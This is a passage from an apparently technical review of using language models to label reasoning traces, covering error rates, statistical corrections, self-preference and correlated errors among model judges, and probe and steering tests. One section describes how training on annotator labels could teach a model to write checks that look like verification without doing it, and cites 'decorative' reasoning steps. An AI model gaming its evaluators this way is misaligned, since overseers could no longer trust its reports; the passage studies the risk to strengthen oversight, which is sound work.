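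The gold set can't entirely exclude the second possibility. The accuracies reported for the two groups of source models imply that only about a tenth of its sentences, or about 700, came from models without reasoning training. If 1% of those were exploring sentences, the evidence that GPT-5 can find exploring in such answers comes from only about seven sentences. Still, it is hard to believe that GPT-5 misses 70% of them when the answers are short and the label depends on tentative wording. The gap is almost certainly real, but the ratio is less certain. R1's reported share is 3.6 times GPT-4o's, and correcting both with the pooled error rates raises the ratio to almost six.

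Labelling errors can more easily explain smaller gaps. In the comparison of methods for shortening traces, Verify fell from 11.4% in the original model to 7.0% with L1 and 9.9% with the method by Arora and Zanette. Even if GPT-5 had made no false checks in the L1 traces, that alone could not explain the fall with L1. GPT-5 would also have had to miss many more real checks. But the fall with Arora and Zanette's method would appear if the rate of false checks had dropped from 3.8% to 2.2%, and the Qwen results suggest that this rate varies by at least that much. The fall with L1 is therefore probably real, while the fall with Arora and Zanette's method is too small to interpret.

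A second annotator provides a more direct test. Lee and colleagues repeated one of their analyses on DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces, using GPT-5.1 in place of Gemini to label the segments and links:

| Source model's comment on a step | Steps correct, Gemini's labels | Steps correct, GPT-5.1's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 78.4% | 78.6% |
| Uncertain | 59.6% | 73.5% |
| Negative | 49.1% | 63.2% |

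With either annotator, the steps that drew favourable comments were correct most often. But the gap in correctness between steps with favourable comments and steps with negative ones was 29 points with the first annotator's labels and 15 with the second's. The first set of labels would therefore make a monitoring tool look about twice as useful as the second would.

### Errors in transitions and sequences

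Many studies also count how often each label follows another. One wrong label usually makes two transitions wrong, the one into the segment and the one out of it. The example trace about multiples of 6, labelled by whole sentences, has the labels Read, Implement, Verify, Verify, Answer. If the annotator labels "So 8 is right" as Implement, one of the five labels is wrong, but so are two of the four transitions. One of those two is a return from checking to calculating that never happened.

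Longer patterns are more likely to be mislabelled because every label has to be right. On the gold set, GPT-5 correctly labelled 91% of Explore sentences, 87% of Verify, 73% of Analyze and 72% of Monitor. If its errors were independent, it would get both labels right in about 66% of the real steps from Explore to Monitor, and all three right in only 47% of the real Analyze–Verify–Analyze sequences. These figures are rough, because errors on neighbouring sentences are probably linked, since the model's earlier labels are part of its input.

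Wrong labels also create false patterns, especially in long stretches of the same kind of work. GPT-5 labelled 3.2% of Implement sentences as Verify. At that rate, a trace with 200 Implement sentences would have six or seven mislabelled as Verify, and most of these would look like a loop from calculating to checking and back.

Li, Fan and colleagues looked for patterns that distinguish one group of traces from another. They used mutual information, which measures how much the presence of a pattern reveals about the group a trace belongs to. A pattern is present if it occurs at least once, so longer traces are more likely to contain a given pattern. If a pattern, real or false, has a one in a thousand chance of starting at any sentence, it will appear in 3% of answers with 30 sentences and in 33% of traces with 400.

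This affects their conclusion about shortened traces. They looked for patterns that each method had lost compared with the original model, whose responses were much longer:

| Method | Average tokens | Highest score for a lost pattern |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2,437 | 0.376 |
| ThinkPrune | 4,054 | 0.151 |
| Arora and Zanette | 5,312 | 0.104 |

They conclude that Arora and Zanette's method best preserves the structure of the reasoning. That may be true, but the scores are in exactly the same order as the trace lengths, and a shorter trace would lose patterns even if its mix of reasoning were unchanged. Counting each pattern per hundred transitions would show whether the scores reflect structure or just length.

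In another analysis, a statistical model used the labels from 500 traces to predict whether each answer was correct. Moving from Explore to Monitor was among the strongest predictors of a correct answer (a coefficient of +0.41), and moving from Explore to Verify was among the strongest predictors of an incorrect one (−0.45). GPT-5 labelled 12% of Monitor sentences as Verify, so some transitions counted as Explore to Verify were really Explore to Monitor. If this error was equally common in correct and incorrect traces, the true difference between the two transitions is larger than the coefficients show. If GPT-5 made the error more often when the source model was struggling, the error created part of the difference. Distinguishing these cases requires separate error rates for correct and incorrect traces.

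### How often wrong labels lead to wrong conclusions

*Large Language Model Hacking* measured how often such errors change a study's result. The term means reaching a wrong conclusion, by accident or on purpose, because of how a researcher set up the annotator, including the choice of model and prompt.

The researchers collected 37 annotation tasks from published social science, such as classifying the political position of a sentence in a party manifesto. Eighteen models labelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses that a label was more common in one group of texts than in another. They ran every test once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels, and compared the results at the usual 5% significance level.

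GPT-4o did best overall. Its results were wrong in these ways:

- **False positive:** it found a significant difference in 26.3% of the cases where the human labels showed none.
- **False negative:** it missed 31.7% of the differences that the human labels showed.
- **Wrong direction:** it reversed another 4.3% of those differences.

With equal weight given to cases with and without a real difference, GPT-4o's labels led to a wrong conclusion 31% of the time. The smallest Llama model's labels did so 50% of the time, close to the 53% for random labels. Even when GPT-4o's labels revealed a real difference in the right direction, the estimated size was off by 40% on average.

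More accurate labels made wrong conclusions less likely but did not rule them out. On one task, some labels with an F1 of 0.93 still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Results close to the significance threshold were the least reliable, with error rates approaching 70%. Some of those errors occur because a p-value just under 0.05 from the human labels counts as a real difference, while one just over it counts as none. The researchers report that their estimates stayed largely stable when they allowed for uncertainty in the human results.

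Deliberate manipulation was easy. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. The researchers therefore recommend fixing the models and prompts in advance and reporting every combination tried.

The study's percentages don't carry over to reasoning traces, because its texts were mostly things like tweets, news articles and manifestos, and GPT-4o is now an old model. But "does source model A check its work more than source model B?" has the same form as the study's hypotheses, so the same kinds of error can occur. Significance tests offer even less protection with traces because the corpora are so large. Suppose there are 50,000 segments from each source model, and about 20% are labelled as checks. A standard test that treats segments as independent then has a margin of error of about half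 a percentage point on the difference between the models. If the share of segments the annotator wrongly labelled as checks were one point higher for one model than for the other, that error alone would look like a decisive finding.

### Combining a small human sample with many model labels

A better correction takes its human labels from the corpus under study. People label a random sample of the segments, and the researcher uses the difference between human and model labels there to adjust the model's share for the whole corpus:

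corrected share = model's share in the corpus + (human share − model's share) in the sample

This is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2023. The formula works even if the annotator is badly biased, because the sample measures the bias directly.

Suppose an annotator labels 100,000 sentences and calls 29.0% of them Verify. People label 500 at random, with these invented results, which resemble GPT-4.1's on the SAT traces:

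| | Annotator chose Verify | Annotator chose another label |
|---|---|---|
| People chose Verify | 92 | 9 |
| People chose another label | 50 | 349 |

In the sample, the human share is 20.2% and the annotator's is 28.4%. The corrected share is 29.0 + (20.2 − 28.4) = 20.8%, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.9 points. Using only the 500 human labels would give 20.2% with a margin of 3.5 points. Adding the 100,000 model labels therefore reduces the margin as much as adding about 225 human labels would. If the annotator's errors were as rare as GPT-5's on the olympiad traces, the reduction would match that from about 700 extra human labels.

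For rare labels, using the model's labels can make the estimate worse. If 1% of segments are really exploring and the model mislabels another 3% as exploring, the corrected estimate has a margin of error nearly twice as wide as one from the human labels alone. Some versions of the method therefore use the sample to set how much weight the model's labels get, including confidence-driven inference, which *Large Language Model Hacking* tested.

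Comparing source models requires people to label a random sample from each, since the annotator may make different errors on each. With 500 sentences per model and errors like those in the table, the margin on the difference is about four points. Checking fell by 1.5 points with Arora and Zanette's method. Reducing the margin to that size would require about 1,800 labelled sentences per model, even with errors as rare as GPT-5's. These margins hold only if the sentences are spread across many traces. If people label whole traces instead, they don't have to read a long passage to judge one sentence, but the margins will usually be wider.

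Design-based supervised learning, by Naoki Egami and colleagues, extends the idea to samples that favour some segments over others. A researcher might want people to concentrate on the segments where two cheap annotators disagree. This is allowed as long as every segment has a known chance of selection above zero, and each correction counts in inverse proportion to that chance. For a share, the estimate is

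(1/N) × the sum over all N segments of [m + (r/π) × (h − m)]

where m is 1 if the model chose the label and 0 otherwise, h is the same for the human, π is the segment's chance of selection, and r is 1 if people labelled it and 0 if they did not.

Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 segments are uncertain. People label 250 of them (one in 40) and 250 of the other 90,000 (one in 360):

| Segments | False checks in sample | Missed checks in sample | Net correction | Weight | Correction in corpus |
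|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 75 | 25 | −50 | 40 | −2,000 |
| Others | 15 | 5 | −10 | 360 | −3,600 |

The total is −5,600 segments, so the correction lowers the model's share by 5.6 percentage points. A researcher who forgot the weights would subtract 60/500, or 12 points. If people had labelled only uncertain segments, most of the bias would have been undetectable from the data.

*Large Language Model Hacking* tested design-based supervised learning and confidence-driven inference on its hypotheses. Using model labels without correction gave false positives in 30% to 38% of cases with no real difference. Both methods sharply reduced this rate, and confidence-driven inference with 100 human labels reduced it to the intended 5%. But both also missed real differences more often, by up to 60 percentage points. This is expected when the margin of error reflects the real uncertainty,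 because 100 human labels are too few to establish a small difference, however many model labels are added.

The study also found that human labels alone worked surprisingly well. A random sample of 100 gave about 10% false positives, and a sample of 1,000 balanced false positives and missed differences better than any method that used a model. The low false positive rate for the sample of 100 is weak evidence of accuracy, because a small sample finds few differences. Even labels assigned at random gave only 8% false positives, but they missed 93% of the real differences.

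### The alternative annotator test

Some researchers prefer to establish once that a model can replace a human annotator and then use its labels as they are. The alternative annotator test, by Nitay Calderon and colleagues (2025), is a statistical method for deciding this. At least three people label the same sample. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well the model and that person agree with the rest. Because the model is cheaper, it can agree slightly less well than the person and still win the comparison. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

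The test suits labelling schemes where people disagree, because it doesn't require a single correct answer. But it judges one label at a time, so it can miss a bias in the share of segments given a particular label. Suppose 20 of 100 segments are checks. Each person misses five and wrongly adds five, so each labels 90 segments correctly and still gets the correct share of 20%. The model misses none but wrongly adds seven. It labels 93 segments correctly and would probably pass, yet its share is 27%. *Large Language Model Hacking* found the same problem in practice, where models that passed the test could still lead to wrong conclusions. The test can help in choosing an annotator, but a study that reports shares still needs people to label a random sample of segments to correct those shares.

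### A consequence for process supervision

Functional labels can also expose errors in other tools. Lee and colleagues found that process reward models often flag Planning and Reflection segments as wrong. Using these scores as rewards could penalise a source model for writing "but I should double-check" and might train it to check less.

Part of the problem is that these reward models were trained on shorter, tidier solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the example Lee and colleagues give, accepts only 4,096 tokens, less than half the length of an average DeepSeek-R1 response to an olympiad problem. But a flag on a plan isn't always a mistake, because a process reward model trained on estimates of success may rightly give a low score to a plan that leads to a dead end, even if the plan states nothing false. The share of flags that fall on plans and comments, 24% to 51%, also needs to be compared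 with the share of all segments that are plans and comments. If that share were half, a reward model that flagged steps at random would put half of its flags there.

A developer who only wants to penalise false statements could ignore the scores on Planning and Reflection segments, but labelling errors would then affect training. The source model would receive no penalty for a faulty calculation that the annotator labelled as Planning, and would still be penalised unfairly for a plan labelled as Reasoning. Before relying on the filter, the developer should have people label a random sample of the flagged steps and count both kinds of mistake.

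## Shared errors and circular validation when models annotate models

The corrections in the previous section all need human labels. Checking one model's labels against another model's is cheaper, but it can look circular, and so can several other habits in this research. People use the word for four separate problems:

- An annotator labels traces from its own model family, meaning related models from one developer.
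- A second model confirms the first model's labels.
- A model proposes the label scheme that it then applies.
- Labels select or reward training data, so later source models learn from the annotator.

These problems don't make it impossible for a model to label a trace. To label "but I should double-check" as Verify, an annotator only has to understand the sentence, and anyone who disagrees can read the same sentence. This is true even if the annotator wrote the trace. By contrast, when a model explains how it reached an answer, readers have to trust its account of its own reasoning. The Verify label doesn't show whether anything inside the source model corresponds to the check.

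### Annotators that label their own family's traces

Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own outputs when it acts as a judge. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that this tendency was correlated with models' ability to recognise their own news summaries. In early tests, good judgement could be counted as bias, because a model should prefer its own answer when that answer is better.

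Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, identify another confound. A judge that got a question wrong is often unsure which answer is better, so it may pick its own by chance. As a control, they replaced the judge's answer with another model's equally wrong one and measured how much more the judge favoured its own. When they repeated four earlier studies with this control, about half of the results lost statistical significance, and they attribute an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B favoured other models' wrong answers slightly more than its own. But on open-ended questions, Gemma 2 9B still favoured its own inferior answers by 22.9 percentage points.

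Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open models judge pairs of answers from all four. When they compared the judges on the same family's answers, every family got more support from its own judge than from the other three, by 3.4 points for Llama and up to 8.4 for Gemma. This effect did not shrink after controlling for human preferences, but it shrank by 61% after controlling for how predictable each judge found the text, so familiarity may explain much of it. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others made Qwen look heavily biased (16 points) and Yi not at all, mostly because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst.

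This comparison doesn't rule out Roytburg and colleagues' explanation. If a Gemma judge is least certain on the questions that Gemma models answer badly, its votes on those questions will be closer to an even split, which raises Gemma's score.

The nearest evidence for functional labels, which are categories rather than preferences, comes from yes-or-no verdicts. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 judges whether outputs met single criteria that a program could verify, such as containing no commas or passing a code test. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed unrelated models' failures. For instructions like the one about commas, the ratio was above 1 for all but one judge, but significantly above 1 for only two. For code, the ratio was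 often much higher. GPT-5's was about 20, although 97% of its code verdicts were correct.

The result for code may come mostly from repeated errors rather than favouritism. A model that misread a problem when it wrote the program may well misread it again when it judges the program. This source of error should be weaker for functional labels, because an annotator can see that a sentence announces a check without solving the problem. There is also less opportunity for favouritism, since labelling a sentence Implement rather than Analyze doesn't make any model look better.

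An annotator's familiarity with its own model family's phrasing could still make it label those traces more accurately than others, or lead it to over-interpret them. Either way, its error rates would differ between source models, which is enough to create a false gap between those models.

In some existing studies, the annotators could share errors with the models they labelled because the models are related. Li, Fan and colleagues used GPT-5 to label responses from GPT-4o and o3-mini, which OpenAI also developed. Gjølbye and colleagues used three annotators, two of which, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, were also source models. Nine of the 11 main source models came from the Llama and Qwen families or were distilled into them. The other two were Phi models, and none of the annotators came from that family. One of these, Phi-4-Reasoning, also gave the most unusual result. Checking was the behaviour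 most closely tied to the study's measure of internal activity in Phi-4-Reasoning, while doubt and changes of strategy were most closely tied to it in the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Phi-4-Reasoning was also trained differently, so the lack of a Phi annotator may not explain the result.

In Beesetty's study, Claude Sonnet 5 classified the failures of twelve models, including its own. It found evidence for more than one kind of failure in 7 of its own 64 failures (10.9%). The figures were higher for two models that solved about as many problems: 18 of 59 (30.5%) for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 24 of 62 (38.7%) for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Sonnet's failures may have been simpler, or Sonnet may have resolved unclear cases differently when the text was its own. Beesetty says the study can't distinguish these explanations. Hiding the author would not necessarily help, because the prompt already told Sonnet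 that it had not produced the transcript, which was false for 195 transcripts.

A crossed design could settle the question for functional labels, though nobody seems to have published one. Annotator models from several families would label traces from each of those families, and people who don't know which model wrote each trace would label the same segments. The table uses invented numbers to show how far each annotator's share of Verify labels is from the human share, in percentage points.

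| | Traces from family A | Traces from family B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator from family A | +6 | +2 | 4 |
| Annotator from family B | +4 | +3 | 1 |

Both annotators overcount checks more in A's traces, so part of the gap may come from how A writes. The other 3 points depend on which model is annotating. Comparing the two annotators on A's traces alone would not isolate this effect, because one annotator might overcount checks everywhere. Awuni and colleagues could compare judges that way only because each judge had the same total support to distribute, whereas labels have no fixed total. With only two model families, the 3 points can't be divided between them, but with three or more, each family's share can be estimated separately. A group should also make the same table for missed checks and for false checks. People label each trace only once, so adding model annotators requires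 no extra human work.

### Models that confirm each other's labels

Suppose that two annotators each label 85% of segments correctly under a scheme with eight labels. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the seven wrong labels, the share on which they agree is

0.85 × 0.85 + (0.15 × 0.15) / 7 = 0.726

or about 73%. Even if each segment had one tempting wrong label that every mistake went to, independent annotators would agree on only 74.5%. If these two agree on 83.5%, their mistakes are therefore related. They may still not be the same mistakes. The table gives three ways in which 1,000 segments could turn out, all with both annotators 85% accurate.

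| | Independent mistakes | Same hard segments, different wrong labels | Same wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 723 | 830 | 775 |
| One right | 255 | 40 | 150 |
| Both wrong, different labels | 19 | 125 | 15 |
| Both wrong, same label | 3 | 5 | 60 |
| Agreement | 73% | 83.5% | 83.5% |

When two annotators find the same segments hard, comparing their labels exposes nearly all the segments both got wrong if they chose different wrong labels, but 60 errors look like confirmed labels if they chose the same ones. A researcher can't tell which has happened from the 83.5% figure alone.

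Human labels on a sample can. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a suitable measure, which is the share of cases where both models give the same wrong answer, out of those where at least one is wrong. It is about 1%, 3% and 27% for the three columns. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that works like kappa but calculates chance agreement from the two models' accuracy, using the formula above. If each annotator gives one definite label, this measure is 0.40 for both of the last two columns, so it shows that mistakes are related but not whether comparing the labels would reveal them.

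Models often give the same wrong answers on multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a leaderboard of four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Choosing strong annotators from two developers therefore doesn't guarantee that their mistakes will be independent.

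Adding more models may not help much either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting did not reveal which one. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 it gives as typical for human forecasters.

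Some of the errors that models appear to share on tests could come from mistakes in the answer key. When the key is wrong, every model that gives the correct answer is marked wrong in the same way, and this happens most often to accurate models. Test questions also depend on knowledge that an annotator may not need. The evidence on functional labels is mixed. The annotator models that Li, Fan and colleagues tested tended to confuse the same labels. But of GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, one overestimated the share of checks and the other underestimated it, so comparing the two would have revealed a problem.

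Shared instructions can also produce shared errors. In Beesetty's study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed better with Claude Sonnet 5 than with the two groups of native speakers, with whom its kappas were only 0.064 and 0.090. New instructions brought Claude close to the native speakers, so the original prompt probably accounted for much of the agreement between the two models. A second annotator that receives the same prompt can help reveal errors specific to the first model, but not errors that the prompt causes in both.

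An overly loose reading of a label is hard to detect by comparing one model's labels with another's. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) had a model and a person label how 100 traces treated a source's claim. The model labeled 79 traces as deferring to the source, while the person labeled 54 that way (kappa 0.39). A second model that applied the label just as loosely would have agreed with the first on most of the extra cases.

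A paper's wording can hide the fact that no human checked the labels. Zhang and colleagues call the categories in one of their figures "human-labeled behavioral concepts", but GPT-5 assigned the labels and people supplied only the definitions.

Human labels break this loop if people make them without seeing a model's suggestions and if some of them play no part in choosing the annotator. Ramineni and colleagues did both. They used 21 of their human-labelled traces to compare annotator models and prompts, and kept 86 for the final test. (These add up to 107, although the paper says that the two people labelled 100.)

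### Schemes proposed by the model that applies them

When a model creates the categories, it may choose distinctions that are easy for it to draw. It will then apply them consistently, and other models may too, but high agreement can't show whether the scheme leaves out something that people would consider important.

*TRACES* gave a model traces already divided into steps and asked it to suggest a type for each step. The researchers merged the suggestions by hand into 13 or 14 types. They support this scheme with three findings: some labels, such as Verification, came up often without prompting; classifiers could learn the types; and earlier work had found that 10 to 20 categories represent reasoning reasonably well. They concede that the scheme may not be optimal. The first two findings show that the labels are consistent, and the third concerns only the number of types.

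Another frequently suggested label was Substitution. It describes a mathematical operation, while Verification describes a purpose, so checking an answer by putting it back into an equation fits both labels. A person designing a scheme might also create overlapping labels, but would have a chance to notice the overlap when writing rules for telling similar labels apart.

In *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025), a model proposes features after reading traces, labels new traces with them, and refines them until the labels reliably distinguish one source model's traces from another's. This tests the labels against independent evidence, because it is known which model wrote each trace. But the method favors features that differ between models. It could keep a verbal habit that has no function in the solution, and it could discard a step such as checking if all the models check equally often.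 The resulting features are better suited to telling models apart than to describing how any one of them solves a problem.

In the ReasonOps test by Lee, Queen and Zou, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest of the three models that applied the operators, even though it had helped to shape them. This is a small piece of evidence against the worry that a model will have an advantage in applying a scheme it helped to shape.

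*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) instead bases its labelling scheme on human cognition and repeatedly revises the annotator's prompt to bring its labels closer to those of experts. The annotator then labelled 277,534 steps of mathematical reasoning. This approach ties the labels to human judgement, but measuring how closely requires a test on expert labels that were not used to revise the prompt.

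Asking people to apply a model's scheme tests only whether they can use it. To test the scheme itself, researchers could ask several people to read a sample of traces and write their own categories before they see the model's. The researchers could then count the segments whose human category has no counterpart in the model's scheme. Even this comparison is not fully independent, because models are trained on a great deal of human writing about problem solving, and a category such as "verification" may come from that writing rather than from the traces.

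### Labels that feed back into training

A developer could keep only the traces with plenty of checking as training data, or reward a source model for each segment labelled Verify. The model might then learn to check its work. It might also learn to write text that the annotator counts as checking. The example trace about multiples of 6 could become:

> We need the number of positive multiples of 6 below 50. 50/6 is about 8.33, so there are 8, but I should double-check. Yes, 8 is right. The answer is 8.

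The trace no longer contains the multiplications, but an annotator could still label the announcement and the verdict as Verify. If the same annotator were later used to measure the effect of the training, its labels would indicate that the training had succeeded.

No published experiment seems to have tested this with functional labels, but there is evidence for related loops. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour student models trained on data from a related model. The related model can be the judge itself, a model it inherits training from or passes training to, or another model in the same family. The paper also found this bias harder to detect than previously known biases. It studied preferences between answers, but the same bias could arise in annotation if training made a source model's traces more like the annotator's own writing.

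Training also passes on an annotator's misreadings. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to label steps from a set of 255,000 as biased or unbiased. Three people independently labelled 100 of the steps using the same instructions. Their kappas ranged from 0.43 to 0.71 with one another but only from 0.07 to 0.36 with the model, despite raw agreement of 71% to 81%. A reward model trained on these labels would learn GPT-4o-mini's judgments of bias, which differ from those the people shared.

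Training on model-made labels can still work. Goel and colleagues trained the stronger model in each of 12 pairs on the weaker model's answers, and the stronger models improved more on tasks where the two differed more. An annotator from an unrelated model family may therefore provide better training labels as well as less biased judgments, although the experiment used task answers rather than functional labels.

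A developer could find out what a source model has learned by training one copy with the label-based reward and another without it, then having people label traces from both without knowing which copy produced them. Suppose the annotator reports that the reward raised the Verify share from 15% to 25%, while the human labels show a rise from 15% to 18%. Seven of the ten points would then come from text that the annotator labels Verify but people do not. Well-written checks could fool people too, so the developer should also run a test that needs no labels, inserting a wrong calculation partway through a trace, letting each copy continue from there, and counting how often it finds the error.

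## Whether the labels match what happens inside the model

If every annotator, human or model, labels "6×8 = 48 and 6×9 = 54" in the trace about multiples of 6 as Verify, their agreement shows that the sentence reads as a check. It doesn't show that the source model's internal activity differs from when it multiplies for some other purpose, or that the model would have answered differently without the check. The model might have reached the answer 8 while reading the question and written the multiplications only because solutions often contain them.

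Human labels are evidence of how the text of a reasoning trace reads. A claim about what happens inside the model requires measurements of its internal activity, and a claim that a checking step affected the answer requires an experiment that changes or removes that step.

### Probes, and the wording they may be reading

A language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a segment's label from these activations. If it succeeds on new segments, the activations contain information about the label.

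Bogdan and colleagues trained a probe to recognise their eight sentence functions from the last-layer activations of a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, averaged over each sentence. They kept each response entirely in either the training or the test data. The probe reached an average F1 of 0.71 across the labels. It recognised 79% of the Uncertainty management sentences and about two thirds of the Self checking ones.

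A probe could reach this score from the wording alone, because activations carry information about the words and GPT-4o assigned the labels from the same words. If GPT-4o labels most sentences that begin with "Wait" as Uncertainty management, the probe only has to detect "Wait". The obvious control is a second classifier that receives only the words of each segment, with the same labels and test data. Bogdan and colleagues report no such comparison.

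Jeong and colleagues probed three models on traces that GPT-5 had labelled with eight operations. They measured the results by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random segment with a given label higher than a random segment without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. The table shows averages over the eight labels.

| What the classifier receives | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma4-31B |
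|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the trace | 0.718 | 0.708 | 0.751 |
| Words of the segment | 0.849 | 0.854 | 0.802 |
| Activations | 0.937 | 0.895 | 0.899 |

Text classifiers that only counted the words in a segment achieved 76% to 90% of the probe's advantage over guessing. The rest of the advantage is harder to interpret because these classifiers ignored word order and everything before the segment. A stronger text classifier might match the probe, and in principle a good enough one must, since a model computes its activations from the text so far. A probe can therefore show what the model has worked out from the text, but not a process that has no basis in the text.

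Other tests make it unlikely that the probes only detect words typical of each label. On segments containing words typical of a different label, AUROC was still 0.919 for Qwen3-8B and 0.884 for Qwen2.5-7B. Common words such as "so" and "the" also had different activations in the middle layers depending on the operation they belonged to. When the researchers prevented the first token of a segment from drawing on the 30 tokens before it, its score for the correct label fell, so the signal depends partly on context. The evidence is weakest for arithmetic, where AUROC was 0.816 among segments full of digits and symbols, and only ten of those segments were arithmetic.

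The probes also worked on faulty steps. Jeong and colleagues trained them on traces with correct answers and then applied them to traces with wrong ones. AUROC was 0.955 for segments with a factual error and 0.971 for comparable segments without one. This fits the distinction between what a segment does and whether it is right, since a wrong multiplication still looks like arithmetic inside the model.

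None of the eight labels is for checking. The full scheme includes labels for validating a strategy and detecting an error, but the main analysis covers only operations that were frequent in all the models' traces. A direct test would compare identical calculations, one from a first attempt and one from a check, at similar positions in their traces. If a probe could still tell them apart, the segments' wording could not be the reason. Jeong and colleagues say their labels approximate functions expressed in the text, not hidden cognitive states.

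### Steering with vectors built from labelled segments

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Steering is a stronger test, because researchers change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Venhoff and colleagues started from the segments that GPT-4o had tagged. For each behaviour they calculated

steering vector = mean activation in segments with that tag − mean activation over the whole dataset

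They rescaled each vector and chose the layer where adding it had the largest estimated effect on the next token, skipping early layers where the vectors closely resembled individual words. Then they added or subtracted the vectors while models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved 50 new tasks. Adding a vector increased backtracking, expressions of uncertainty and example testing, and subtracting it reduced them.

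The paper doesn't say who or what scored these responses, but GPT-4o probably did, because it annotated the reasoning in the paper's experiments and the steered response printed there has the same tags. The result is still informative, because GPT-4o could have found no change. But the same labeling error could affect both the steering vector and the scoring. If GPT-4o tags almost every sentence beginning with "Wait" as backtracking, the vector would partly represent writing "Wait". Steering would then produce more of these sentences, and GPT-4o would count them as backtracking even if the model kept to the same approach. People who didn't know which responses were steered could count real changes of approach instead.

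For the behaviour of adding knowledge, the printed example shows a change in content as well as phrasing. The model was asked for the probability of drawing exactly two hearts in three cards. With the vector for this behaviour applied, it explained that a deck has four suits and that hearts are one of them, and then defined combinations. These are clearly recalled facts, though a single example can't show how often this happens.

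Mislabelled segments also mix one behaviour's vector with another's. If a tenth of the segments tagged as backtracking express uncertainty instead, about a tenth of the backtracking vector comes from uncertainty. Venhoff and colleagues found that these two vectors were moderately similar, and suggest this is because models often express doubt before they change course. Confusing the two behaviours during annotation would also make their vectors similar. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4o missed some behaviours and reported others that were not there.

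Zhang and colleagues looked for directions like these without using labels. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of individual steps. This kind of network learns to rebuild activations from a small number of recurring components. Some components corresponded to reflection or backtracking, and steering with them changed how much reflection or backtracking the model wrote. Because the autoencoder was trained without labels, an annotator's mistakes can't have shaped the components. But the researchers still needed labels to say which components corresponded to reflection, so mistakes could affect the interpretation.

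### Whether a segment affects the answer

Steering can make a model write more checks, but that doesn't show the checks have any effect. To measure a sentence's effect, Bogdan and colleagues first tried interrupting the model after each sentence and making it answer immediately, 100 times per sentence. By this measure, calculations had the largest effect. But an earlier sentence that sets the plan may make a calculation inevitable, in which case the effect should be attributed to the plan.

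They therefore let the model continue 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it, and compared the final answers. From the first group, they kept only the continuations where the model replaced the sentence with one that had a different meaning. They scored each sentence by the KL divergence between the two distributions of answers, which is 0 if the distributions are the same and grows as they differ. Sentences labeled as planning or uncertainty management scored highest, and self-checking sentences scored lower.

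The trace about the base-16 number 66666 shows why the method matters. The share of continuations that ended correctly fell steadily over sentences 6 to 12, while the model pursued the wrong answer of 20 digits. It rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model started a full conversion of the number. Forcing an answer at sentence 13 misses this rise because the model hasn't yet done the conversion.

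Checks can be useful despite a low average score. A check that confirms a correct answer doesn't change it, and an average obscures the few checks that find a mistake. Bogdan and colleagues also left out every sentence after the point where over 98% of continuations gave the same answer, and many checks come after that point. Their main results come from 20 traces by one model.

Checks can also affect the text without correcting the answer. In one of the 20 traces, the model counts how often the digits 4 and 8 appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. After it wrote "Wait, that seems quite a large difference", five later sentences that revisit the count became 25 to 32 percentage points more likely. The model had counted 48 fours in the units place instead of 49, and its final answer was still wrong. An annotator who labels those sentences as checks describes the text correctly, even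 though the checks failed.

Lee and colleagues also found that causal dependencies between steps do not follow the relations in the text. A *verify* link in ReasoningFlow describes only what the text presents, and the model may have written the verdict without using the check. Some of the mismatch could arise because causes are hard to measure. Bogdan and colleagues estimated the effect of one sentence on another in two ways, by resampling and by blocking the model's attention to the earlier sentence. The two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.20.

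In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025), Jiachen Zhao and colleagues measured how much each reasoning step influenced the final answer. They found many "decorative" steps, which look like reasoning but have almost no effect on the answer. Some of these were self-verification steps, which is the most direct evidence against assuming that a step labeled Verify affects the answer.

Other checks do change answers, for better or worse. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) let models make a first attempt, then prompted them to verify each step. Qwen 3.5 9B's accuracy on logical deduction puzzles rose from 27.5% to 77.5%, while Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on another logic test fell from 87.5% to 65%. Each test had only 40 problems, and a prompted check may work differently from one that the model starts on its own.

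### Labels from the text and labels from activations

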